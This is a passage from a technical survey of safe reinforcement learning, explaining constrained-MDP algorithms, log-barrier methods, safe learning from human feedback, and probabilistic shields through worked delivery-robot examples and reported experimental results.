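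The proof assumes that cost changes smoothly with the state, but a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise does not. With such a cost, the running total stays at zero until the crash, so the test compares each new risk with the full budget. With a budget of 0.05 and a perfectly safe backup, a robot that takes a 1% risk at every step passes every test, but its chance of crashing within 100 steps is 63%. The same test is too strict for the delivery robot, because it rejects the short route every time, as SAILR does with a low threshold. For one-off failures, dividing the limit among the steps, as *RECREG* does, is safer.

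In simulation, SOOPER started from policies trained under the wrong dynamics and then learned under the right ones. It kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and no other method that stayed within the limit performed clearly better. It also stayed within the limit when learning to balance a pole from 64 × 64 pixel images.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a controller choosing 60 actions per second. The trusted policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the car's reward roughly doubled during learning, while its measured cost stayed within the limit. This is better evidence than a simulation result, because the real car had delays in its steering and its position measurements. But someone could reset the car after every attempt, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without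 resets as an open problem.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent can also decide before an episode starts whether a policy is safe enough to run. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that does this, called OptPess-LP, for problems with a finite number of states and actions and a fixed number of steps per episode, H. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it knows one strictly safe policy, whose expected cost c₀ is below the threshold d.

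The agent uses its data so far to estimate the reward and cost of each action in each state, along with a margin of error that shrinks as 1/√N after N visits. It then adds a multiple of this margin to both estimates, which makes unfamiliar actions look more rewarding, as in ordinary exploration, but also more dangerous. Before each episode, the agent uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d.

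At first, the margins may be so wide that no policy qualifies. The agent therefore runs its known safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below (d + c₀)/2, halfway between the policy's true cost c₀ and the threshold d. After that, the agent has some room to try other policies.

For the delivery robot, let the cost be 1 if it falls and 0 otherwise, let d be 0.05, and let the known policy be the long route, with c₀ = 0.01. The robot takes the long route until its pessimistic estimate of the risk is down to 0.03. It has never tried the short route, so its pessimistic estimate there is 1. If it takes the short route with probability p, its pessimistic cost is

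p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.03

which is within 0.05 if p is at most about 2%. The robot can therefore begin to try the short route in one episode out of 50. When more data have brought the two estimates down to 0.15 and 0.02, it can do so in 23% of episodes. As the estimates approach the true values, this share approaches 4/9, the best policy for a robot that knows the risks.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the threshold. The leading term of the regret after K episodes is proportional to

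H³ √(S³AK) / (d − c₀)

apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Because regret grows with √K, running four times as many episodes halves the average loss per episode. The gap d − c₀ measures how much room the known policy leaves for exploration. Halving it doubles the leading term.

The constants in the theorem are very large. The algorithm multiplies the cost margin by 1 + HS because an error in the transition probabilities can affect the cost of every later step. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a trillion episodes and α = 0.05, reducing this margin to 0.01 for one action takes about 17 billion visits. The reward bonus must be larger than this margin by a factor of 1 + 4H/(d − c₀), to make up for the good policies that the pessimistic cost excludes at first. When d − c₀ is 0.04, this factor is about 1,000. The proof shows that learning under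 the limit is possible in principle, but a practical version would need much narrower margins, which would not have the same guarantee.

Ruling out any violation can take many more episodes than allowing a small one, even if only the final policy has to meet the threshold. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives upper bounds on the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy. The bound for a final policy with no violation is H²/ζ² times the bound for one with a small violation, where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ measures how far below the threshold a policy can get. With 10 steps and ζ = 0.05, the factor is 40,000.

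Newer algorithms use the known safe policy more directly. Two of these are in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), where rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, and in Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent has several goals to balance. Both mix the safe policy with an exploratory one. In the second paper, the agent makes a random choice between the two at the start of an episode and keeps to it until the end. If the exploratory policy's cost might be as high as w, the agent chooses the safe policy with probability

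(w − d)/(w − c₀)

With w = 1, d = 0.05 and c₀ = 0.01, this is 96%, so the agent explores in only 4% of episodes. Before the random choice is made, the expected cost is at most 0.05, but in the episodes that explore it could be as high as 1.

### When no safe policy is known

An agent has to run some policy in its first episode, so it can't guarantee that every policy it uses is safe unless it already knows a safe one. For driving, Li and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious rule-based controller that keeps strict speed limits. The guarantee depends on this first policy being as safe as the designer thinks. If a delivery robot's "safe" route has a 6% risk instead of the 1% the designer estimated, the route exceeds a 5% limit from the first trip.

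An agent that doesn't know a safe policy can still limit its total violation. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know only that a policy with cost c₀ exists. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and aims for a threshold stricter than d. The gap between this threshold and d starts large and shrinks roughly as 1/√k in the episode number k. The total violation then stays below a constant, however many episodes the agent runs.

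This constant can be enormous. It grows with H⁴S³A/(d − c₀)², which is 200 billion in an example with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a gap of 0.04. The total also lets savings in one episode cancel overruns in another, a weakness that Efroni and colleagues had pointed out. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also uses a safety margin that shrinks over time, but its almost constant bound applies to the sum of the overruns alone, so savings can't cancel them.

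Even under this limit, individual episodes can still be unsafe. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states the same about its own cumulative guarantees.

### Staying away from the boundary

OptPess-LP needs a table of every state and action, which a robot with continuous movements doesn't have. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly, without building a model of the environment. They use an algorithm called LB-SGD, which Usmanova and colleagues had proposed for optimisation problems in general. It maximises the return plus a log barrier:

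B(θ) = J(θ) + ν · log(d − J_c(θ))

The margin, d − J_c(θ), is the amount by which the policy's expected cost is below the threshold. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so B is always highest at some distance from the boundary. The weight ν controls this distance. In each update, the barrier pushes the policy away from the boundary with a strength proportional to ν divided by the margin. With ν = 0.01, this ratio is 0.25 at a margin of 0.04 and 10 at a margin of 0.001.

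Even with the barrier, a single large update could jump over the boundary. LB-SGD sets the size of each update using a cautious estimate of the remaining margin and of how fast the update would use it up. This lets the policy move quickly when it is far from the limit, but only in small steps when it is close.

Near the boundary, the agent also needs much better estimates. The number of runs needed for one accurate update grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin multiplies it by 16. This growth is the main disadvantage of staying safe. To find a policy within ε of the best, LB-SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, while a comparable method that keeps only the average violation at zero needs on the order of 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64 for LB-SGD and by 16 for the other method.

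Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy from the first to the last meets the threshold. They assume that a safe starting policy is known, that every point close to the boundary has a direction that leads away from it, and that the policy stays random enough to keep exploring. With one constraint, the number of samples their analysis requires grows with 1/(1 − γ)²², where γ is the discount factor. This term is 10⁴⁴ when γ = 0.99.

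Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a small grid, where it and two other methods stayed safe. The other two did so only after the researchers had tuned the size of the updates by hand, while LB-SGD set the size from its own data. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the high number of samples is unavoidable or only a result of their algorithm and proof.

### Learning from human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) extends the log barrier to agents that receive no numerical reward or cost. Language models are often trained this way, with people judging which of two responses is more helpful and whether a response is harmless. The aim is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping a harmlessness score above a threshold.

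ZO-LBPG estimates both the margin and the direction of improvement from yes-or-no answers. To estimate the margin, it collects judgments from many evaluators on whether each response is acceptable, and converts the share of positive answers into a score. To estimate the direction, it makes small random changes to the model's parameters, and evaluators judge whether the new responses are better or worse than the old ones. Repeating this with many random changes shows which way to adjust the parameters.

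The slightly changed models also produce responses that people read, so they have to be safe too, but LB-SGD's guarantee covers only the main sequence of policies. ZO-LBPG keeps the random changes small compared with the margin and limits each update to using at most half of the margin. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the models used in training then meet the threshold, including the slightly changed ones. The leading term in the number of responses is again 1/ε⁶, but the number of human answers grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε requires 256 times as many human answers.

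They compared ZO-LBPG with a method that uses Lagrange multipliers. On a small artificial problem with three constraints, about two thirds of the other method's policies broke at least one constraint. None of ZO-LBPG's did. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with these results:

| | ZO-LBPG | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|
| Policies below the harmlessness threshold | 0% | 43.5% |
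| Smallest margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The safer method was less helpful, but it still achieved more than half of the other method's improvement. The test was limited because the researchers trained only eight parameters and used other models to simulate the evaluators. With the stated settings, each full run of 300 updates needs about 157 million answers, far more than anyone could collect from people.

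### Tolerated risk and confidence error

All the guarantees with the words "with high probability" involve two different ways to fail. Even if the agent's estimates are right, a policy that meets a limit of δ can have bad luck and fail. The estimates can also be wrong, with probability at most α, and then the policy's real risk may be far above δ. For any one episode,

P(failure) = P(failure, estimates right) + P(failure, estimates wrong) ≤ δ + α

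With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the total probability of failure is at most 6%. A designer who wants at most 5% in total could set δ to 0.04 and keep α at 0.01.

The two numbers have different effects over many episodes. Failures from bad luck are usually spread across episodes, so a fleet of robots with a 5% risk per trip will lose about one robot in 20 on each round of trips. Wrong estimates affect a whole training run, so with α = 0.01, up to one run in 100 may repeatedly use policies that exceed the limit.

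In LB-SGD, the number of runs per update grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing α from 1% to one in a million only about triples the runs. Such a small α can be necessary because the chances of error in separate updates add up. With 10,000 updates and one constraint, each update needs an error probability of one in a million to keep the total at 1%.

Papers often use the letter δ for the confidence error, which makes it easy to mistake one number for the other:

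| Method | Limit in the paper | Confidence error in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| SAILR | δ, on the discounted probability of failure | None, because errors in the risk estimate raise the limit through σ |
| SOOPER | d, on expected cost | δ |
| OptPess-LP | τ, on expected cost | δ |
| RECREG | ε, on the probability of any violation | The sum of δ_t over all steps |

*RECREG* includes a theorem on how much data an agent needs to check an action's risk with a learned model. The agent must have tried every action in every state often enough. If it looks 10 steps ahead and allows an error of 0.01, the required number of visits is on the order of a million times the number of states. The theorem does not provide a safe way to make these visits.

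### What "zero violation" means

In the theorems for OptPess-LP and similar methods, "zero violation" means that every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the threshold. If the threshold for a delivery robot is a 0.05 risk of a wreck per trip, the robot can have zero violation and still wreck on about 50 of every 1,000 trips.

The same applies to the experiments. The race car's total cost stayed within its limit, but the car may still have touched a tyre. A language model with a positive harmlessness margin has an expected score above the threshold, but it can still give some harmful responses. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also distinguishes this kind of limit from safety with high probability at every step, which it calls a substantially harder problem.

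If a permanent failure has a one-off cost of 1 and the threshold is δ, zero violation limits the probability of failure to at most δ. But setting the threshold to zero isn't a workable way to rule out failures. No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so the gap d − c₀ would be zero and the bound on OptPess-LP's regret would be infinite. The log barrier would fail too, because even a perfectly safe policy would have a margin of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

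## Can the limit be enforced one action at a time?

The designer of an agent often knows the dangers in advance, even when the rewards still have to be learned. In a warehouse, for example, the designer may know how the other vehicles move and which positions count as a collision, but not the best delivery schedule. A separate program, called a shield, can then check each action before the agent carries it out and replace any action that is too dangerous. SAILR also checks each action, by comparing it with a backup policy, whereas a shield uses a model of the dangers and needs no particular backup policy.

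### Blocking every action that could lead to failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classical shield for learning agents. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, which must include everything that could really happen. Before learning starts, an algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks every action that could take the agent out of this set. For example, if a car is driving towards a cliff, the shield makes it brake while it still has room to stop.

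A shield of this kind keeps every policy safe, however badly the agent has learned, and never changes an action of a policy that was already safe. Checking one action at a time is enough because a run that never leaves the set can never fail.

The classical shield is difficult to use because the model has to include unlikely events. If the delivery robot has a one in a million chance of falling on any street, the shield keeps it at the depot forever. If it could also fall at the depot, the shield would allow no action. Heck and colleagues therefore use a version that allows only the safest actions in each state, but a robot that can stay where it is at no risk would still have to stay there.

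### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more permissive rule. They define an action's risk as the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and chooses the safest available action at every later step. Their δ-shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ lowest risk of any action in that state

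With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, it may take only the safest action, and with δ = 0, it may take any action. A larger δ is therefore stricter, unlike a larger risk tolerance.

This δ limits each action's risk relative to the lowest risk available in that state, not the overall probability of failure. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a risk of up to 0.02 where the lowest is 0.01, and up to 0.8 where the lowest is 0.4. If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, so the delivery robot again stays at the depot. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule so that, as with SAILR, at least one action always passes, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

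They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots and avoids ghosts. The shield's model can leave out the dots, which reduces it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². On a small map with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, the shielded agent won only 7%, because a shield that looked ten steps ahead could not stop the ghosts from surrounding it.

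Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make failure very likely. The risk calculated for each action assumes that the agent will choose the safest action at every later step, but the shield may allow another risky action at the next step.

A fixed limit on each action's risk has the same weakness. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for a set number of steps with high enough probability. If no action passes, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe. To keep the calculation manageable, it ignores the risks the agent has already taken.

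### Why the shield needs a memory

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross two kerbs. At each, it can take a shortcut with a 0.06 risk of falling or a detour with no risk, and the limit for the whole trip is 0.10. Either shortcut alone is acceptable. If the robot takes both, its risk is

1 − 0.94² = 0.116

which is over the limit. A shield that checks only whether each action's risk is below 0.10 allows both shortcuts. An additive δ-shield, which allows a fixed amount of risk above the lowest in each state, does no better. If the amount is at least 0.06, it allows both shortcuts, and if it is smaller, it allows neither.

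Whether the second shortcut is acceptable must depend on what the robot did at the first kerb, and can also depend on how it made that choice. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the first kerb and always takes the shortcut at the second, its total risk is 0.5 × 0.116 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.088, which is within the limit. The shields that Heck and colleagues study therefore have access to the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions.

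### An impossibility theorem

When the limit is zero, a classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both, even with a perfect memory.

Their proof uses the fork from the earlier example, with two equally likely states, a harmless and a harmful action in each, and a limit of 0.5. Three policies matter:

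| Policy | In state 1 | In state 2 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | Harmless | 0.5 |
| B | Harmless | Harmful | 0.5 |
| C | Harmful | Harmful | 1 |

Suppose the agent arrives in state 1 and proposes the harmful action. It could be following A or C, and the shield has the same information in both cases. Since A is safe, a shield that leaves safe policies unchanged has to allow the action. It also has to allow the harmful action in state 2, because the agent might be following B. The shield therefore never interferes with C, which is certain to fail.

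A small change to the environment adapts the example to a different limit. For a limit of 0.10, the agent could fail immediately with probability 0.05, reach the fork with probability 0.10, and otherwise remain safe permanently. Its total risk is then at most 0.10 exactly when its risk at the fork is at most 0.5, so the same argument applies.

With a limit of zero the problem disappears. A and B are then unsafe too, and the shield can block both harmful actions.

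### Guessing what the agent would do elsewhere

A shield without access to the agent's plans has to rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues construct one shield designed for the best case and another for the worst.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have chosen the safest actions everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk along the path the agent has taken:

Σ_k P(history up to step k) × (risk of the choice at step k − lowest risk in that state)

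The total may not exceed an allowance, which is the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. At the two kerbs, the allowance is 0.10. The first shortcut uses 0.06. The robot reaches the second kerb with probability 0.94, so another shortcut would use 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056 more and bring the total to 0.116, and the shield blocks it. At the fork, however, the optimistic shield fails. The harmful action in either state uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the allowance, so the shield allows it in both states and therefore permits policy C.

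The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have chosen the most dangerous actions everywhere else. The agent may therefore take risks only once even the worst policy consistent with its behaviour so far would meet the limit. At the kerbs, the worst policy has a risk of 0.116. If the robot takes the first detour, the worst remaining policy has a risk of 0.06, so the shield allows the second shortcut. But it blocks the plan of taking the first shortcut and then the second detour, which has the same total risk. At the fork, it blocks both harmful actions.

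Heck and colleagues also define saturated shields. A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it left any other policy unchanged. At the fork, for any p from 0 to 1, one such shield allows the harmful action with probability at most p in state 1 and at most 1 − p in state 2. The total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Each p gives a different saturated shield, so somebody has to choose how to divide the allowed risk between the two states.

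| Shield | Is the result always safe? | Which safe policies does it leave alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No, it only ensures that some safe policy could have produced the choices so far | All |
| Pessimistic | Yes | Those that have ruled out every unsafe policy before taking a risk |
| Saturated | Yes | As many as possible, but which ones depends on the shield |

A saturated shield always exists, but the proof gives no general way to compute one. Heck and colleagues work towards one by starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then going through a log of situations and the choices the agent proposed in them. They permit each choice if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters, because a choice added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one.

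The shield can also add permitted actions while the agent is working, but only between episodes. If it could add them during an episode, then at the fork it would permit the harmful action in whichever state the agent reached by chance, because it had not yet permitted the one in the other state. The agent would fail in either state, even though the shield's permitted set was safe at every moment. The online version therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

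### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a battery management problem. The next table gives the results for a drone agent that had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. It had a 24% chance of failing within 50 steps, above the 20% limit.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
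|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield | 0% | 21% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 24% | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 21% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |
| Built online | 16% | 54% |

The δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical shield in every test, because each environment had a way to avoid all risk. The additive version often either matched the classical shield or allowed every action. In the corridor with a limit of 5%, an agent that chose actions at random failed 73% of the time under the optimistic shield, about as often as without a shield. The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed hardly any more than the classical one.

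The two constructed shields used the risk the designer was willing to accept, and they were usually the most permissive of the shields that met the limit. One exception was the larger drone task, again with a limit of 20%, where the additive δ-shield allowed 92% of the greedy agent's choices at a failure rate of 14%, while the online shield allowed 73%. The δ-shield worked well for that agent, but its rule didn't guarantee that it would.

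Removing the log-based shield's memory, so that it used only the current state, reduced the share of choices it allowed in the table's drone task to only 24%. In the battery problem, though, the version without memory sometimes allowed more. The online shield checked at least 700 choices per second, so speed should not be an obstacle in problems of this size. The comparison measured how many choices each shield allowed, not how much reward the agents earned, and losing a few important choices may hurt an agent much more than losing many trivial ones.

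### Giving the agent a risk budget

A shield can avoid guessing if the agent declares its plans in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a risk budget to every state. At the start, the budget equals the tolerated risk δ. Whenever the agent acts, it chooses probabilities for its actions and also declares a budget for every state it might reach next. The shield enforces two conditions:

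1. The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current budget.
2. The budget for each state must be at least the lowest risk achievable from there.

Together, these conditions guarantee the limit. A failed state has a risk of 1, so the agent must give it a budget of 1. The first condition keeps the average budget from rising above δ. Since budgets are never negative, the probability of having failed is at most the average budget, and therefore at most δ.

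At the two kerbs, the robot starts with a budget of 0.10. If it takes the first shortcut, it needs a budget of 1 for the 6% of cases in which it falls. The budget b for the second kerb must therefore satisfy

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × b ≤ 0.10

which gives b ≤ 0.043. The second shortcut has a risk of 0.06, so the robot can take it with a probability of at most 0.043/0.06, or about 71%. Its total risk is then exactly 0.10.

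At the fork, the agent has to divide its budget between the two possible next states before a random transition takes it to one of them. It can declare budgets of 1 and 0, which lets it follow policy A, or 0 and 1, which lets it follow policy B. It can't declare 1 for both, so it can't follow policy C. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields use only the history and the current choice, while here the agent has also committed to a budget for the state it doesn't reach.

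Because the shield limits probabilities instead of forbidding individual actions, it also allows the delivery robot's best policy, the mixture of routes that SAILR rules out.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can learn inside the shield meets the limit, including the poor ones it tries during training. They also prove that, if the lowest achievable risks are exact, the best policy inside the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it. In practice, the algorithm only estimates these risks, and the estimates must never be too low, because an underestimate could break the safety guarantee. If some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires, the reward lost to overestimates shrinks to zero as the estimates improve.

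The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions and exact knowledge of every transition probability that affects safety. The agent may still have to learn the rewards. The limit covers the whole run without discounting, so the agent can't meet it by postponing a failure. The method makes the learning problem larger, since the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions.

In the experiments, the agent learned six tasks with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, under limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. It reached almost the highest possible reward in all four grid worlds, where it had to avoid bombs or lava.

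Two standard constrained methods, CPO and a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, seemed to learn the constraints but earned much less reward than the shielded agent. The comparison favours the shield because it started with an accurate model of the dangers, while the other two methods had to learn them from experience. Those two also seemed to struggle particularly with strict limits. When the researchers raised the limit to 50%, CPO found the best policy on two tasks, although more slowly than the shielded agent.

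### When the model of the dangers is uncertain

A shield's guarantee depends on its model, so it can fail if the model is wrong. If the designer believes that each shortcut has a risk of 0.03 when it is really 0.06, the budget calculation allows the robot to take both, and the total risk is 0.116 instead of the calculated 0.059.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with a set of plausible values estimated from data. The agent's budgets must satisfy the first condition even under the worst values in the set. If the sets contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows is safe in the real environment. Because the sets may miss the true probabilities, the guarantee has a confidence error α as well as a tolerated risk δ. In the paper's experiments, the robust shield kept agents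 within the limit, while a shield that used only the best estimate of each probability sometimes did not. Agents using the robust shield also earned more reward as the number of samples grew. The method does need a source of data, such as earlier runs or a simulator.

Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the agent learns. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose the data show that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never gets the data that might show it to be safe. An optimistic shield allows it and may expose the agent to a risk as high as 30%.

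*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not use a model of the environment. A neural network learns to estimate the lowest cost achievable after each action, and the shield uses these estimates to control a budget for expected cost. During training, the agent can therefore exceed its threshold by an amount that depends on the network's errors, which may be large early on, when the network has seen little data. The proof that the shield still allows the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

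## Why can a policy meet its threshold and still do its task badly?

A delivery robot that never leaves its depot meets any limit on the probability of failure, even zero, but it delivers nothing. A constraint only rules policies out, so how well the agent does its task depends on how good the remaining policies are and whether the learning algorithm finds the best of them.

A safe policy can have a low return because no policy within the limit does better, or because the algorithm failed to find one that does. If no better policy exists within the limit, the designer has to accept the low return or reconsider the limit. Otherwise, the designer can keep the limit and improve the learning.

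### The price of risk

The delivery robot has so few choices that its best possible return at every limit is easy to work out. If δ is below 0.01, even the long route is too risky to take every time. The robot can take it with probability δ/0.01 and otherwise stay put, which gives an expected return of 400δ. If δ is between 0.01 and 0.10, the robot can mix the two routes. Taking the short one with probability p gives a risk of 0.01 + 0.09p and a return of 4 + 6p, so the best return is

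4 + (6/0.09)(δ − 0.01) ≈ 4 + 66.7(δ − 0.01)

From δ = 0.10 upwards, the robot can always take the short route, and loosening the limit further gains nothing.

| Limit δ | Best policy | Expected return | Gain from loosening the limit, per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay put | 0 | 4 |
| 0.005 | Long route half the time, otherwise stay put | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | Always the long route | 4 | 0.67 |
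| 0.05 | Short route 4/9 of the time, otherwise long | 6.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | Always the short route | 10 | 0 |

An extra percentage point of risk is worth 4 below δ = 0.01 and about 0.67 above it. It is worth more below because it lets the robot make deliveries it would otherwise not make at all.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of failure probability. If an algorithm subtracts λ for every failure, the short route is worth 10 − 0.10λ, the long route 4 − 0.01λ, and staying put 0. The short route is best when λ is below 66.7, the long route when λ is between 66.7 and 400, and staying put when λ is above 400.

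A designer can use the constraint's shadow price to check whether δ is sensible. With a limit of 0.005, the shadow price is 400, so the designer is in effect treating a wrecked robot as a loss of 400 units of return. If a wreck is really as bad as losing about 150 units, that limit is too strict, and a limit of 0.05, with a shadow price of 67, is too loose. At 150 units, the robot should always take the long route, which corresponds to δ = 0.01. This check only makes sense for harm that the designer is willing to trade off against return, such as a broken robot.

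A safety constraint does not always reduce performance, and it can even help an imperfect learner. In the Mars example, the constraint kept the rover out of a crater that its exploration bonus did not account for.

### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

Let J₀ be the best return without a limit, J_δ the best return within the limit, and J(π) the return of the policy that the agent actually learned. The total loss splits into two parts:

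J₀ − J(π) = (J₀ − J_δ) + (J_δ − J(π))

The part in the first bracket is unavoidable as long as the limit and the environment stay the same. Some feasible policy earns J_δ, so switching to it would remove the part in the second bracket.

Suppose the risk limit is 0.05 and the robot has learned to take the long route every time, earning 4 instead of the short route's 10. Better training could recover 2.67 of the 6 lost units, but the other 3.33 are unavoidable unless someone makes the short route safer. If the short route's risk fell to 0.05, the robot could take it every time and earn 10 under the same limit.

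Some avoidable loss comes from how a method enforces the limit. SAILR cannot mix the two routes, so it earns exactly 4 when the threshold is low. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues shows that a shield with access only to a run's history must interfere with some safe policies to stop every unsafe one. The other common causes are how the agent estimates risk, explores and adjusts its multiplier.

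### Safety margins and overestimated risk

An agent that can estimate its risk only to within half a percentage point might aim for δ − 0.005 to be sure of staying within δ. How much return it loses depends on how much return the extra risk would have added. This margin lowers the delivery robot's best return from 6.67 to 6.33 at δ = 0.05, but from 4 to 2 at δ = 0.01.

A margin can also come from the training objective. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water. If the designer adds a reward for staying well away from danger, the robot may keep so far from the pond that it never reaches the rock.

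Their method, IP3O, still rewards the agent for keeping its cost below the threshold, but limits how much it can gain this way. Let x be the cost minus the threshold, so that x is negative for a safe policy. The penalty is ηx when x is positive and

ηα(e^(x/α) − 1)

when x is negative, where η is the strength of the penalty and α sets how quickly the incentive fades. With α = 1, a policy one unit inside the limit gains only 37% as much from a further small reduction in cost as a policy at the limit, and a policy three units inside gains 5%.

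The choice of α matters because the incentive to reduce risk never quite disappears, even below the limit. Hazra and colleagues require η to be at least the optimal multiplier, which is 66.7 for the delivery robot at δ = 0.05. Suppose η is 100. With α = 0.01, the robot's best policy keeps its risk 0.4 percentage points below the limit and loses 0.27 units of return. With α = 1, the incentive hardly weakens over such small differences in risk, so the robot always takes the long route and loses 2.67 units. The paper's bound on the worst-case error also grows with both η and α.

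Overestimating a risk works much like adding a margin. If the delivery robot estimates the short route's risk at 20% instead of 10%, it takes that route only 21% of the time under a 5% limit. Its return falls to 5.26, and its true risk is 2.9%. Moldovan and Abbeel's correction for uncertainty produces an error of this size when it doubles the estimated risk of an uncertain way back.

SOOPER's pessimistic cost estimates can likewise make its trusted policy take over when the best policy would have stayed within the budget. Wendl and colleagues therefore separate the return lost because the learner hasn't found the best plan from the return that unnecessary takeovers would lose even if it had. They prove that the second loss shrinks as the model's uncertainty falls.

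### When the agent has to learn what counts as dangerous

Overestimated risk is harder to avoid when nobody has written down the cost function. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) train a cost model on the judgments of people who compare pairs of runs and label each run as safe or unsafe. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to learn from comparisons, ranks runs well but can get the size of their costs wrong, which matters because the constraint applies to the average cost.

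For example, suppose 95 out of 100 runs have a cost of 10 each, and the other five have a cost of 300 each because one collision led to several more. The average cost is 24.5, which is over a threshold of 20. If a model correctly ranks those five runs as the worst but estimates their cost at only 60 each, the estimated average is 12.5 and the policy looks safe.

The paper's remedy is a "dead zone" above the threshold. During training, the model has to give every unsafe run a cost that exceeds the threshold by a margin, and the paper proves that this makes the upper tail of the learned costs heavier. The margin reduces the risk of underestimating costs, but too large a margin would lead the model to overestimate them. If the model gave each very bad run a cost of 1,000 instead of 300, a policy with two such runs in 100 would have an estimated average of 29.8 instead of its true average of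 15.8, and the agent would reject a policy that meets the threshold.

An agent can also learn what is safe from demonstrations. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out one reason an earlier method is too cautious. The method estimates the probability that each step is safe and multiplies these probabilities over the whole run, so 100 steps estimated at 99% each give the run only a 37% chance of being safe. A single unfamiliar step can also make a whole run look dangerous.

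The SafeQIL method evaluates each state separately. The agent receives mostly the ordinary task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations, and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. An agent that has strayed can therefore still gain by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated action.

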